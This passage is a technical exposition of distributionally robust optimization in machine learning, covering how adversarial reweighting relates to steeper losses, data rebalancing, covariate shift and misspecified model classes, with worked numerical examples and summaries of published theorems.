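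Suppose every email is 70 per cent likely to be spam and the adversary can reweight the emails within a Pearson ball of radius 0.1. If the model favours spam, legitimate emails have the higher loss, so the adversary gives them more weight. It can lower the share of spam to $0.7-\sqrt{0.1\times0.21}$, or about 55.5 per cent. The best score against this mixture is about 0.22, compared with 0.85 in ordinary training. The robust model therefore puts the probability of spam at about 55.5 per cent instead of 70, but it still labels every email as spam.

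A larger ball would not let the adversary push the share of spam below one half and so reverse the prediction. Suppose it set the mixture to 40 per cent spam and 60 per cent legitimate. The best response would be to label emails as legitimate, with a loss of 0.51 on legitimate emails and 0.92 on spam. The adversary would then be putting extra weight on the label with the lower loss. It could raise the expected loss from 0.67 to 0.79 by returning to the original mixture of 70 per cent spam, which uses none of its budget.

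The general proof works by the same contradiction. Suppose the robust classifier predicts something other than the most probable label at some inputs. Because the loss is calibrated, the predicted label must be the most probable one after reweighting, so the adversary must have given it a larger weight than the originally most probable label. The adversary can move a little weight from the predicted label to the other one while keeping the total probability the same. This makes the two weights more even, so the divergence does not increase, but it raises the expected loss because the classifier has a lower loss on the label it predicts. The original weights were therefore not the worst case, contrary to assumption.

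This argument changes only the weights of two labels at some inputs. It works because the joint ball lets the adversary set each weight separately.

The exception is an input to which the adversary gives zero weight. The classifier's output there does not affect the weighted loss, so the argument does not determine it. A Pearson adversary with a large radius can give easy inputs zero weight. The output is still partly constrained, because the adversary would give the input weight again if its loss were high enough. Hu and colleagues also show that at least one robust solution agrees with the Bayes classifier everywhere, and Le and colleagues restate the theorem in this weaker form. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence and a bounded loss, all weights are positive, so the exception never arises.

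Ties are also a problem. With a radius of 0.25, the adversary in the email example can reach an even split between the two classes. A score of zero has a logistic loss of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, on every email, so reweighting the emails doesn't change its loss. Any other score now has a higher worst-case loss. The robust solution therefore gives every email a score of zero, which doesn't favour either class. If the developer's software treats zero as "legitimate", the classifier misclassifies 70 per cent of the emails.

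In practice the developer has only a sample. Hu and colleagues left open whether robust training with a fixed radius approaches the ideal robust solution as the sample grows. Duchi and Namkoong proved that it does for models with a fixed number of parameters, under standard regularity conditions.

### A steeper loss does the adversary's work

By Theorem 3, every stationary point of robust training is also a stationary point of ordinary training on the same data with a steeper loss. A stationary point is a set of parameter values where the gradient of the training objective is zero. The theorem covers any model with a single real-valued output that is differentiable in its parameters, including linear models and deep networks, and it does not require unlimited data or an unlimited model class.

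Let $\hat y_i=g_\theta(x_i)$ be the model's output on example $i$. When differentiating the robust loss, one can treat the adversary's weights as fixed (a result known as Danskin's theorem), so a stationary point satisfies

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N r_i\,\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial \hat y_i}\,\nabla_\theta g_\theta(x_i)=0 .$$

The weights $r_i$ never decrease as the loss increases. Suppose one example had a loss of 0.2 and a weight of 2, and another had a loss of 1.4 and a weight of 0.5. Swapping the two weights would leave the average weight and the divergence unchanged but raise the sum of weighted losses by 1.8, so the adversary would not have chosen the original weights. Examples with equal losses can share their weight equally, again by the convexity of $f$, so $r_i=h(\ell_i)$ for some non-decreasing function $h$.

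We can define a new loss whose slope is $h(\ell)$ times the slope of the original. The equation then becomes the condition for a stationary point of ordinary training with the new loss. This training has no adversary, and the new loss itself gives more weight to badly fitted examples.

The new loss is an increasing function of the old one, and that function is the integral of $h$. The table lists the new loss for three common adversaries, using the dual forms of the robust loss that Duchi and Namkoong give. In the table, $\tau$ is a threshold that depends on the radius and the losses, the subscript plus means that negative values count as zero, and constant factors are left out.

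| Adversary | Weight of an example with loss ℓ | Steeper loss |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler | $\exp(\ell/\gamma)$ | $\gamma\exp(\ell/\gamma)$ |
| Pearson | $(\ell-\tau)_+$ | $\tfrac12(\ell-\tau)_+^2$ |
| CVaR | 1 above $\tau$, 0 below | $(\ell-\tau)_+$ |

Lemma 1 of Hu and colleagues shows that the steeper loss is convex and calibrated if the original loss is convex and calibrated and depends only on the margin, and if $h$ is positive at the loss of an example with a margin of zero. The slope of the steeper loss at a margin of zero is then a negative number times a positive one, so it is negative, as calibration requires. Hu and colleagues conclude that robust training has the same target as ordinary training, which is the best classifier for the training distribution.

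They call the condition on $h$ mild, and with Kullback-Leibler it always holds, but with CVaR it can easily fail. The logistic loss at a margin of zero is 0.69, so the condition requires $\tau$ to be below that. But if the model misclassifies more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the training examples, the worst fraction $\alpha$ consists entirely of mistakes, so $\tau$ is at least 0.69 and the lemma does not apply. With $\tau=1$, for example, the steeper loss is flat for all margins above about −0.54, so mistakes with margins between −0.54 and zero have no influence on training.

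For linear models with a convex loss, both training problems are convex, so a stationary point they share is a global optimum of both. For neural networks, the theorem shows only that the two problems have the same stationary points, so a minimum of the robust objective need not be a minimum of the ordinary one.

### From the logistic loss to the exponential loss

With the logistic loss and Kullback-Leibler weights at $\gamma=1$, the steeper loss is a familiar one. An example with margin $z$ has a weight proportional to

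$$\exp\big(\log(1+e^{-z})\big)=1+e^{-z}.$$

The slope of the logistic loss is $-e^{-z}/(1+e^{-z})$. Multiplying it by the unnormalised weight $1+e^{-z}$ gives $-e^{-z}$, the slope of the exponential loss. So when the radius makes $\gamma=1$ at the solution, a stationary point of robust logistic training is also a stationary point of ordinary training with the exponential loss. The two losses agree up to an added constant and the constant that normalises the weights.

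The size of the slope determines how strongly an example pulls on the model during training.

| Margin | Logistic loss | Pull, logistic | Factor $1+e^{-z}$ | Pull, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 0.73 | 3.72 | 2.72 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 0.95 | 21.09 | 20.09 |
| −5 | 5.01 | 0.99 | 149.41 | 148.41 |

An example with a margin of −3 is a confident mistake, because the model gives the correct label a probability of under 5 per cent. Under the logistic loss its pull is 0.95, already close to the limit of 1. Under the exponential loss its pull is about 20, and it keeps growing as the mistake gets larger.

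Suppose a model has a margin of 3 on 99 training examples and −3 on the last one. With the logistic loss, the 99 correct examples together pull about five times as hard as the misclassified one. With the exponential loss, the misclassified example pulls about four times as hard as all the others together. The corresponding adversary gives the misclassified example a weight of about 17, so it makes up 17 per cent of the reweighted data instead of 1 per cent. This takes a radius of about 0.33, less than the 0.5 that Hu and colleagues use in their experiments. If that example is mislabelled, the model shifts towards fitting the wrong label.

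Other values of $\gamma$ give other steeper losses, which all belong to a family that Sypherd, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *A Tunable Loss Function for Robust Classification*, studied for different reasons. Their losses have a tuning parameter, here called $a$, which is 1 for the logistic loss and ½ for the exponential loss. They proved that every loss in the family is calibrated and that the best score is $a$ times the log-odds of the labels. A little algebra shows that the steeper loss at temperature $\gamma$ is the member with

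$$a=\frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}.$$

For emails that are 70 per cent spam, the best score is thus 0.42 at $\gamma=1$ and 0.17 at $\gamma=0.25$. The usual conversion turns these scores into spam probabilities of 60 and 54 per cent. A stronger adversary makes the model less confident but never changes the sign of the best score.

### What the theorems do not rule out

Robust and ordinary training can still give different classifiers. Two calibrated losses agree on the best label when the model can score each input independently and there is plenty of data. With a limited model or little data, they can put the decision boundary in different places, as the logistic and exponential losses can.

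Sypherd and colleagues, for example, drew points from two overlapping clusters, one for each label, and trained linear classifiers on 98 examples of one label and two of the other. They compared the boundaries, averaged over 100 runs, with the best boundary for a population with equal numbers of both labels. The boundary for $a=0.65$, which corresponds to $\gamma\approx1.9$, was closer to this benchmark than the logistic one. A steeper loss therefore helped when the proportions of the labels shifted, at least when one label had almost no training examples. With balanced and correctly labelled data, all the losses they tried gave the Bayes boundary, and when some labels were wrong, a less steep loss did better.

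Robust training can also lower the worst-case surrogate loss, as intended. Among the methods Hu and colleagues compared, it gave linear models the lowest worst-case logistic or cross-entropy loss on test data. On the *adult* data set, with a Pearson ball of radius 0.5, the worst-case loss was 0.61 after robust training and 0.69 after ordinary training. The average loss was higher after robust training, at 0.41 compared with 0.33.

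The results with the Kullback-Leibler ball show that such an improvement can mean very little. In six of the seven tasks with two labels, the robust model had a worst-case loss of 0.69, compared with 0.91 to 1.28 for ordinary training. But a model that gives both labels a probability of one half for every input also has a loss of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. In most of these tasks, the robust model's average loss was also 0.69 or just below. Reweighting had little effect on these models mainly because their scores were close to zero. The sign of even a tiny score still gives a prediction, but the robust models' ordinary error rate was no lower than that of ordinary training in any of the six tasks.

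A lower worst-case surrogate loss is therefore weak evidence of fewer mistakes. Le and colleagues proved that the only losses that rank every pair of classifiers in the same order as the error rate, on every data set, are the 0-1 loss and versions of it that are rescaled or shifted by a constant for each label. Cross-entropy is not one of them. The same result holds for worst cases over the Wasserstein balls they study. They also found pairs of trained image classifiers in which the one with lower cross-entropy had the higher error rate.

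### Why regression is different

Theorem 3 also applies to regression, but its consequences there are very different because the training loss is usually also the test loss. Regression uses the model's output directly, without converting it into a label, so changing the output changes the result.

Suppose that in a given year 90 per cent of insured households claim nothing and 10 per cent claim 10,000 euros. An insurer with no other information wants to predict a household's claim with a single number. Ordinary training with the squared error gives the mean, 1,000 euros. An adversary with a Pearson ball of radius 0.5 can raise the share of households with a claim to about 31 per cent, and robust training then gives about 3,120 euros. With claims measured in thousands of euros, the worst-case squared error falls from 26.0 to 21.5, while the squared error on the original population rises from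 9.0 to 13.5. Robust training here gives up some average performance to improve worst-case performance, which the insurer may well want.

Suppose the insurer only wants to predict whether a household will make a claim, and trains with the logistic loss against the same adversary. The predicted probability of a claim rises from 10 to 31 per cent. Both are below one half, so the prediction is still "no claim". The adversary has changed the model's output by as much as in regression, but the prediction depends only on whether the probability is above one half. The change would matter to an insurer who used the probability itself, for example to set a premium.

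Robust regression also amounts to training with a steeper loss, so Hu and colleagues warn that it can be extremely sensitive to outliers and advise users to make sure the data contain none.

### Robust training as ordinary training on other data

In the equation for a stationary point, the weights can also be treated as part of the data instead of part of the loss. The robust solution is then a stationary point of ordinary training with the original loss on a reweighted data set. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, proved that this holds for a much broader class of uncertainty sets than f-divergence balls.

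Their first theorem is about a finite set of distributions, such as those of several subpopulations. If the expected loss on each is differentiable, every local minimum of the largest expected loss is a stationary point of ordinary training on some mixture of the distributions. To see why, consider a point that is not stationary for any mixture. No weighted average of the losses' gradients is zero there, so some direction decreases all the losses at once. A small step in that direction lowers the largest loss, so the point is not a local minimum.

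An infinite set needs more assumptions, because the mixtures might not converge to any distribution. Słowik and Bottou rule this out by requiring the set to be tight, which means that a single bounded region contains almost all the probability of every distribution in the set. This always holds if the examples come from a bounded domain, as images do. They also require the loss gradient to be bounded and to change at a limited rate as the parameters change.

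The converse holds for a slightly more general objective, which subtracts a constant from the expected loss on each distribution before taking the largest. The constants can allow for some distributions being harder than others. Every local minimum of ordinary training on a mixture is also a local minimum of this objective when the constant for each distribution is the solution's expected loss on that distribution. If the loss is convex in the parameters, stationary points are global minima and the equivalence is exact.

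Without convexity, ordinary training on a mixture of the distributions can fail to find the robust solution. Słowik and Bottou give an example with a single parameter $w$ and two expected losses, $\tanh(1+w)$ and $\tanh(1-w)$, each with a tiny quadratic term added. The larger of the two is lowest at $w=0$, where both are about 0.76. But $w=0$ is a local maximum of their average, so training on an equal mixture would move away from it. They suspect that such cases mostly disappear in very large networks, but say that this needs more evidence.

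The equivalence also leads to a simple training method. A developer trains on a mixture of the subpopulations, measures the loss on each, increases the share of those with the highest losses and continues training. In the simplest version, each round adds another copy of the examples from the subpopulation with the highest loss. In an illustration with a linear classifier, ordinary training gave 97 per cent accuracy on a majority and 58 per cent on a minority, while the robust solution gave 83 and 82 per cent.

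In general, a developer has to solve the robust problem to know which mixture of data to collect, because the mixture depends on the loss, the set of distributions and the constants. Słowik and Bottou therefore argue that robust training moves the difficulty into choosing these three things. Theorem 2 adds a more specific limit for the full joint ball. If the model class contains every function, then apart from ties, the reweighted data have the same most probable label as the original data at every input that keeps any weight.

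## How a wrong model class changes the answer

Theorem 1 holds for every model class, so under the full joint ball and the 0-1 loss it does not matter whether the class contains the Bayes classifier. It can matter when the adversary is more restricted. A natural restriction is that the weights may depend on the input but not on the label, so the adversary can produce only covariate shifts. Statisticians had studied such weights long before machine learning researchers let an adversary choose them.

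### Reweighting for a known shift

Suppose the developer expects a covariate shift and knows the distribution $q(x)$ of the test inputs. The density ratio then depends only on the input, and the expected test loss can be estimated by importance weighting, which multiplies each training example's loss by $q(x_i)/p(x_i)$. For ordinary parametric models with plenty of data, this weighting makes a difference only if the model class is misspecified.

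Halbert White proved a version of this for least-squares regression in 1981. He showed that if the class contains the true regression function, the weighted and unweighted fits converge to the same solution for any fixed non-negative weights, as Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014) recount in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*. White used this result as a diagnostic, in which an economist reweights the data, refits the model, and concludes that the model is wrong if the two fits differ by more than chance allows.

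When the model class does not contain the true relation, the best fit can depend on where the inputs lie. Suppose the true relation is $y=x^3-x+1$, the model is a straight line, and the training inputs are spread evenly between −1.5 and 2. The best line has a slope of about 1. Between −0.5 and 0.5, however, the curve falls, and the best line for that stretch has a slope of −0.85. If all test inputs come from the middle stretch, the line for the whole range has a mean squared error of about 0.37, not counting noise, and the line for the middle has 0.0004. If the true relation were a straight line, both fits would give that line.

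Shimodaira (2000) worked out the best weights for prediction in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. The density ratio is the best weight when the model is misspecified and data is unlimited, while equal weights, as in ordinary training, are best when the model is correct. For moderate sample sizes, the best choice lies between the two, and Shimodaira selects it with an information criterion, which estimates the expected loss from the training data.

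Weighting reduces the precision of the estimate by making it depend on fewer examples. If all examples are equally noisy, a weighted average of $N$ of them is only as precise as a plain average of $N/(1+\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the Pearson divergence of the test distribution from the training distribution. At $\delta=0.5$, a weighted average of 1,000 examples is as precise as a plain average of about 667. A developer whose model is correct loses this precision without gaining anything from the weighting.

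Shimodaira compared ordinary training only with other ways of weighting. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024) proved that, for a broad range of well-specified parametric models and with enough data, no method at all can improve on the worst-case guarantee of ordinary maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. The shift still increases the error. In linear regression with $d$ independent features of equal variance, moving the mean of the test inputs by $a$ standard deviations raises the error from a multiple of $d$ to the same multiple of $d+a^2$. With 10 features and a shift of 5 standard deviations, the error is 3.5 times as large, and weighting cannot reduce it. For misspecified models, they found cases in which ordinary maximum likelihood converges to the wrong parameters and the weighted version converges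 to the right ones.

The result does not carry over to every flexible model. *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (2025) summarises earlier work on kernel ridge regression, which fits smooth functions of almost any shape. In that work, ordinary training learns at the best possible rate if the density ratio is bounded. If the ratio is unbounded but its square has a finite average, capped weights achieve the best rate, even though the model class is correct.

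### When the weights are uncertain

Developers rarely know the density ratio and have to estimate it from unlabelled test inputs. Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2024) point out in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* that errors in the estimated ratio pass into the fitted model and can shrink more slowly than the usual sampling error. They add a second estimate, of the average outcome at each input, so that the method converges to the right answer if either estimate converges to its true value.

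Even a good estimate of the density ratio doesn't guarantee a good model. The experiments in *TILT* (2026) include regression problems with deliberately misspecified models, where a shift in the test distribution calls for importance weights. As the shift grew, weighting with the ordinary density ratio deteriorated rapidly because the weights varied more and more.

A common compromise is to raise the density ratio to a power between zero (ordinary training) and one (full weighting). According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), the best degree of correction depends on how large and heavy-tailed the weights are, how accurately one can estimate them, how noisy the labels are, and how wrong the model is. Since a developer knows none of these exactly, the paper averages over models with different degrees of correction instead of choosing one.

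In some applications the developer controls the source of the shift. *Learning through Capacity Awareness to Minimize Hospital Readmissions* (2026) considers a hospital that predicts which patients will be readmitted. The hospital observes readmission only for patients it has discharged, so its discharge policy determines the distribution of the training inputs. If the risk model is well-specified, ordinary training finds the true risks under any discharge policy. If the model is misspecified, the fitted model may depend on the policy even with unlimited data. The hospital can correct for this by weighting each discharged patient by the inverse of their probability of discharge.

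### A game with weights on inputs

When no test inputs are available, the developer may still have a rough idea of what could change, such as the age distribution of the patients. Wen and colleagues turn this into a game between a learner and an adversary. Leaving out regularisation, the learner solves

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\alpha}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N w_\alpha(x_i)\,\ell_i,\qquad w_\alpha(x)=\sum_j \alpha_j k_j(x),$$

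where the weights average one and each $\alpha_j$ lies between zero and a limit $B$. The developer chooses the functions $k_j$ in advance. Each could be an indicator for one age group, or a bell-shaped bump centred on one data point. The adversary then chooses only how much of each function to use.

Two patients with identical records therefore get the same weight, even if the model is right about one and wrong about the other. Patients with similar records get similar weights if the bumps are broad. Narrow bumps make the adversary stronger because it can concentrate weight on a small set of inputs.

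The width of the bumps matters a great deal in a finite sample. If no two training examples share an input, giving each input its own weight also gives each example its own weight. The adversary can then pick out the mislabelled examples, just as it can in the joint ball. Requiring the weights to depend only on the input therefore makes no difference unless they must also be smooth or coarse.

Wen and colleagues use two definitions to describe when this adversary affects the choice of model.

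- A model is a pointwise dominator if at every input its expected loss is at most that of any other model in the class.
- A model is a dominant strategy if its expected loss is at most that of any other model under every weighting the adversary may choose.

A correctly specified class always contains a pointwise dominator when the loss is cross-entropy, because no prediction has a lower expected cross-entropy than the true probabilities. For the 0-1 loss, the Bayes classifier is a pointwise dominator. A pointwise dominator is in turn a dominant strategy against any adversary whose weights depend only on inputs, since a model that is at least as good everywhere is at least as good on any average. This gives the chain

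$$\text{well-specified}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{pointwise dominator}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{dominant strategy}.$$

The converse of each implication is false. A class with a single model has a pointwise dominator, however bad that model is. A dominant strategy against one particular adversary can also exist without a pointwise dominator. Wen and colleagues describe a relation that is a straight line except at a single input, which might represent a cancer patient whose tumour disappeared on its own. Some other line fits that patient better, so no line is best at every input. But if inputs vary continuously, smooth weights give a single input negligible probability, so the original line is still the best choice under all such weights.

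If the model class has a dominant strategy, meaning a model that no other model in the class beats under any allowed shift, a developer with enough data gains nothing from knowing which shift will occur. Otherwise, every model in the class is worse than some other model under at least one allowed shift.

### Ordinary training finds the dominant strategy

Wen and colleagues show in Theorem 4 that ordinary training finds a dominant strategy whenever one exists, provided two conditions hold. The weights must be linear in $\alpha$, as they are above, and equal weights for all examples must lie strictly inside the set of allowed weightings, so that the adversary can move away from equal weighting in either direction.

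To prove this, we subtract a dominant strategy's expected loss from that of the ordinary solution. The difference is never negative under an allowed weighting, because the other model is dominant. With equal weights it cannot be positive either, because the ordinary solution has the lowest loss there, so it is zero. If the difference were positive under some other allowed weighting, a small step from equal weights in the opposite direction would make it negative, because it changes linearly with $\alpha$. That is impossible, so the difference is zero under every allowed weighting, and the ordinary solution is also a dominant strategy.

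A developer can therefore test whether a dominant strategy exists by training one model in the ordinary way and another against the adversary, then comparing their worst-case losses. A dominant strategy has the lowest worst-case loss in the class, so if the robust model has a lower worst-case loss than the ordinary one, no dominant strategy exists and reweighting can help against some shift. Wen and colleagues also prove that, under standard conditions, a model's worst-case loss on a sample converges to its true value as the sample grows.

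The test works in only one direction, since there may be no dominant strategy even when the two losses are equal. Wen and colleagues consider such cases contrived and found none in their experiments. Their view is plausible for smooth losses and models with continuous parameters, but such cases are easy to find with the 0-1 loss and a short list of classifiers.

The earlier blood pressure example is such a case if the adversary can at most double either at-risk group. The two single-threshold rules then have worst-case error rates of 10 and 16 per cent, so ordinary and robust training choose the same rule and the test shows no gap. But if only the low group doubles, the rejected rule makes fewer mistakes than the chosen one, so a clinic that knew this shift was coming would benefit from reweighting.

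Kato and Kawarazaki (2019) propose a related test in *Model Specification Test with Unlabeled Data* that requires unlabelled test inputs. They fit a linear regression once without weights and once weighted by the estimated density ratio. If the coefficients differ significantly, the model is misspecified. If they do not, the model may still be wrong, but the developer can use the same fit for the training and test populations. This test is narrower than the one by Wen and colleagues because it concerns one shift rather than a set of shifts.

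### From toy curves to cancer patients

Wen and colleagues first tried their test on two artificial problems, each with 500 inputs spread evenly between −1.5 and 2 and a little noise in the outcomes. The true relation was the line $y=x+1$ in one problem and the cubic $y=x^3-x+1$ in the other. They fitted straight lines to both and varied the width of the adversary's bumps from about 1.1 down to 0.02.

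On the linear problem, the ordinary and robust fits had nearly the same worst-case loss at every width. On the cubic problem, the robust fit had a clearly lower worst-case loss, even against a moderately strong adversary. The adversary put its weight where the ordinary line was furthest from the curve, while the robust line had no very large errors anywhere.

They then used eight public classification data sets with 208 to 1,000 examples each, and two regression data sets. One of these, *Auto-mpg*, contains fuel consumption figures from three cities, so training on one city and testing on another gives a natural shift. The other contains the survival times of 1,523 cancer patients, with 40 features such as sex, cancer stage and measurements at diagnosis. The models were linear, and the classifiers used the hinge loss, a surrogate that is zero for examples with a margin of at least one and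 grows linearly as the margin falls below one.

The gap between ordinary and robust training was statistically significant for both shifts in *Auto-mpg*, but for only one of the eight classification data sets, *Liver disorders*. It was not significant for the cancer data. When Wen and colleagues replaced the linear models with more flexible ones based on Gaussian kernels, the gaps shrank and none remained significant. They conclude that revising the model can be a good alternative to correcting for the shift.

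This fits the theory, but how many data sets pass depends on the strength of the adversary. Wen and colleagues chose a medium strength because it separated the data sets. Every linear model passed against a weak enough adversary and failed against a strong enough one, as one would expect if no model of real data is exactly right. Finding no significant gap on a few hundred examples also does not prove that the flexible models had a dominant strategy. A model flexible enough to fit every training example would raise a separate problem, because the adversary would have no training losses to exploit.

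In a second set of experiments, Wen and colleagues checked whether reweighting helped where the test had found a gap. For classification, they made shifted test sets by letting the adversary weight held-out examples and keeping those with high weights more often, which left about a tenth of each data set. They compared unweighted training with three existing reweighting methods and with their own, robust covariate shift adjustment (RCSA), which limits the adversary to weightings that roughly match the averages of the test inputs.

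Reweighting lowered the test loss on *Liver disorders* and *Auto-mpg*. RCSA did about as well as the existing methods. On the data sets where linear models had passed the test, no method lowered the loss significantly, and some raised it.

The cancer data gave the same result under two quite large shifts. In one, the balance of men and women differed between the training and test data. In the other, about 90 per cent of the training patients had stage 4 cancer, while about 63 per cent of the test patients had earlier stages. A large change in the inputs did not by itself make reweighting useful. All these comparisons used surrogate or squared losses, so they are only indirect evidence about how many mistakes a classifier makes.

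### Two regions with equally noisy labels

A small example with the 0-1 loss shows which limits on the adversary change the choice of classifier. Suppose the inputs fall into two regions of equal size, A and B, and there are two possible labels. At every input, the less probable label occurs 10 per cent of the time, so the Bayes classifier is wrong 10 per cent of the time in both regions.

Suppose the developer can choose only between two other classifiers. The uneven one has an error rate of 10 per cent in region A and 30 per cent in region B. The even one has an error rate of 22 per cent in both. On the training distribution, the uneven classifier's error rate is 20 per cent and the even one's is 22 per cent, so ordinary training selects the uneven one.

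One adversary can change the sizes of the regions, giving either up to 75 per cent of the total weight. At that limit, the Pearson divergence is 0.25. A second adversary has the same divergence limit but uses a joint ball, so it can weight each example separately.

| Classifier | Region A | Region B | Ordinary error | Joint ball, δ = 0.25 | One region up to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 10% | 30% | 20% | 40% | 25% |
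| Even | 22% | 22% | 22% | 43% | 22% |
| Bayes | 10% | 10% | 10% | 25% | 10% |

The uneven classifier still does better than the even one against the joint ball, as Theorem 1 requires, but it does worse against the adversary that resizes regions. When region B makes up 75 per cent of the total, the uneven classifier's error rate is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 30, or 25 per cent, whereas the even classifier's is 22 per cent whatever the sizes of the regions. The uneven classifier becomes the worse of the two once the adversary can raise region B above 60 per cent of the total.

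The joint adversary does more damage to the uneven classifier but shifts less weight to its weak region. It gives every mistake a weight of 2 and every correct answer a weight of 0.75, regardless of region. Region B grows only from 50 to about 56 per cent of the data, because the classifier gets 70 per cent of the examples there right, and those lose weight. Many of the mistakes that gain weight are due to label noise, and even the Bayes classifier would make them.

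If the developer's class also contained the Bayes classifier, all three criteria would select it. Ordinary training and the region adversary select different classifiers only because neither of the other two is best in both regions.

### Three adversaries and two kinds of class

The same reasoning applies to other adversaries. In the table below, "no change" means that a classifier with the lowest ordinary error in the class also has the lowest worst-case error. The analysis assumes that the developer knows the training distribution exactly and can minimise the 0-1 loss directly.

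| What the adversary can change | Class contains the Bayes classifier | Class does not contain it |
|---|---|---|
| The weight of every example (joint ball) | No change | No change |
| The weight of every input (input-only ball) | No change | Choice can change if label noise varies |
| The proportions of groups | Choice can change if groups differ in their labels at the same input | Choice can change |

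Theorem 1 gives both results for the joint ball. For the input-only ball and a well-specified class, the Bayes classifier has the lowest worst-case error because it has the lowest expected error at each input, and therefore under any weighting of the inputs.

With an input-only ball and a misspecified class, the adversary has no effect on which classifier is chosen if the labels contain no noise. Each classifier is then either always right or always wrong at a given input, so the proof of Theorem 1 applies unchanged.

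With two labels, the same is true if the noise is equally strong at every input, as in the example with two regions. Any classifier has an expected error of 10 per cent where it agrees with the Bayes classifier and 90 per cent where it disagrees. Its worst-case error therefore depends only on the share of inputs where it disagrees, which is 12.5 per cent for the uneven classifier and 15 per cent for the even one. Under an input-only Pearson ball of radius 0.25, their worst-case errors are about 33 and 36 per cent, so the uneven classifier is again better. The choice changed in that example only when the adversary had to move each region as a whole as well as keep the labels fixed.

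When the amount of label noise varies across inputs, letting the adversary weight inputs freely can change which classifier training selects. Suppose regions A and B are equally likely, and labels are noise-free in A but wrong 40 per cent of the time in B. One classifier makes the best prediction throughout B but is wrong on 16 per cent of A, for a total error of 28 per cent. A second is perfect in A but predicts the less probable label throughout B, for a total of 30 per cent. Ordinary training selects the first. If the adversary uses CVaR weights at level 0.1 that depend only on the inputs, the first classifier has an expected error of 88 per cent on its worst tenth of inputs, and the second has 60 per cent. Robust training would therefore select the second. The Bayes classifier, with 40 per cent, would again be better than both.

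The effect of changing group proportions depends on whether the groups overlap in their inputs. If each group occupies its own region of inputs, the change is a covariate shift, and with a well-specified model class the choice of classifier stays the same. If the same input can belong to several groups with different label frequencies, the change alters the relation between inputs and labels, so the training distribution's Bayes classifier need not be optimal under the new proportions.

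Suppose a tenth of patients are ill, and a test is positive for 80 per cent of ill patients and 10 per cent of healthy ones. Only 8 of every 17 patients with a positive test are ill, so the Bayes classifier labels everyone healthy and is wrong 10 per cent of the time. A classifier that follows the test is wrong 11 per cent of the time. If the adversary can raise the share of ill patients to half, about 89 per cent of patients with a positive test are ill in the new population. Labelling everyone healthy is then wrong 50 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for following the test. Robust training therefore selects the classifier that follows the test, even if the model class contains all four possible rules for using the result and is thus well-specified.

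When the model class is misspecified, changing the group proportions can change which classifier is chosen, as in the example with two regions. But the same classifier may be best for both the average and the worst proportions, as in the blood pressure example.

A model class can contain the Bayes classifier without containing the true probabilities, in which case it is well-specified for the 0-1 loss but not for cross-entropy. For example, a linear model might be able to represent the best boundary but not how the probabilities change on either side of it. When cross-entropy is used as a surrogate loss, the boundary found in training can then depend on the input distribution. An input-only adversary can therefore change the trained classifier even where the table lists "no change". Whether the change reduces mistakes depends on the problem.

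### A small misfit can become a large error

Wen and colleagues argue informally that reweighting cannot help much if some model in the class is close to the truth everywhere. If a line stays within $\varepsilon$ of the true curve at every input, its squared error, not counting noise, is at most $\varepsilon^2$ on any distribution of inputs. This bound holds for that line, but ordinary training may choose a different model.

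Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) show how much this can matter in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that some model in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of the true regression function at every input. The test inputs may come from any distribution whose density ratio to the training distribution is at most $C$, and the developer has no information about which one. They prove that ordinary training on $N$ examples from a finite class $\mathcal F$ has a squared error on the test distribution of at most the order of

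$$C\varepsilon^2+\frac{C\log(|\mathcal F|/\eta)}{N},$$

where $\eta$ is the permitted probability of failure. The second term shrinks as data accumulate but the first one does not. They also construct cases in which ordinary training with unlimited data has an error arbitrarily close to $C\varepsilon^2$, although the class contains a model with an error of at most $\varepsilon^2$. They call this misspecification amplification.

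Their construction needs only two models. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $C=25$, the good model is off by 0.1 at every input, so its mean squared error is 0.01. The bad model is exactly right on 96 per cent of the training inputs and off by slightly less than 0.5 on the other 4 per cent. Its mean squared error is slightly less than 0.04 × 0.25, or 0.01, so ordinary training selects it. If the test inputs all come from those 4 per cent, the density ratio there is 25 and the bad model's error is almost 0.25, while the good model's is still 0.01.

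Without noise in the outcomes, robust training with CVaR at level 0.04 would select the good model, because this adversary can put all its weight on the worst 4 per cent of examples. With noisy outcomes, it could spend that weight on the noise instead. Amortila and colleagues propose a method that is less vulnerable to this, disagreement-based regression. It solves

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\max_{g\in\mathcal F}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf 1\{|f(x_i)-g(x_i)|\ge\tau\}\Big[(f(x_i)-y_i)^2-(g(x_i)-y_i)^2\Big].$$

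The adversary here chooses a rival model $g$ rather than weights. The comparison counts only inputs where the two predictions differ by at least $\tau$, so a model cannot offset large errors on some inputs with many tiny advantages on others. Subtracting the rival's loss, an idea related to regret, keeps noise that affects both models from dominating the comparison.

With $\tau=3\varepsilon=0.3$ in the example, the method ignores most inputs, because the two models differ by only 0.1 on them. On the other 4 per cent, the models differ by at least about 0.4 and the good model has the lower loss, so the method selects the good model.

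With this threshold, Amortila and colleagues prove that the error on the test distribution is at most $17\varepsilon^2$ plus a statistical term of the same order as for ordinary training. Apart from a small set of inputs that shrinks as data accumulate, the chosen model is within $4\varepsilon$ of the truth, which contributes $16\varepsilon^2$ to the bound. The good model's own error contributes the remaining $\varepsilon^2$. The $17\varepsilon^2$ term does not depend on $C$ and equals 0.17 in this example, compared with almost 0.25 for ordinary training. For density ratios below 17, $C\varepsilon^2$ is lower than the new guarantee, but the method may do better than its guarantee, as it does here. A variant reduces the factor to 10 but learns more slowly.

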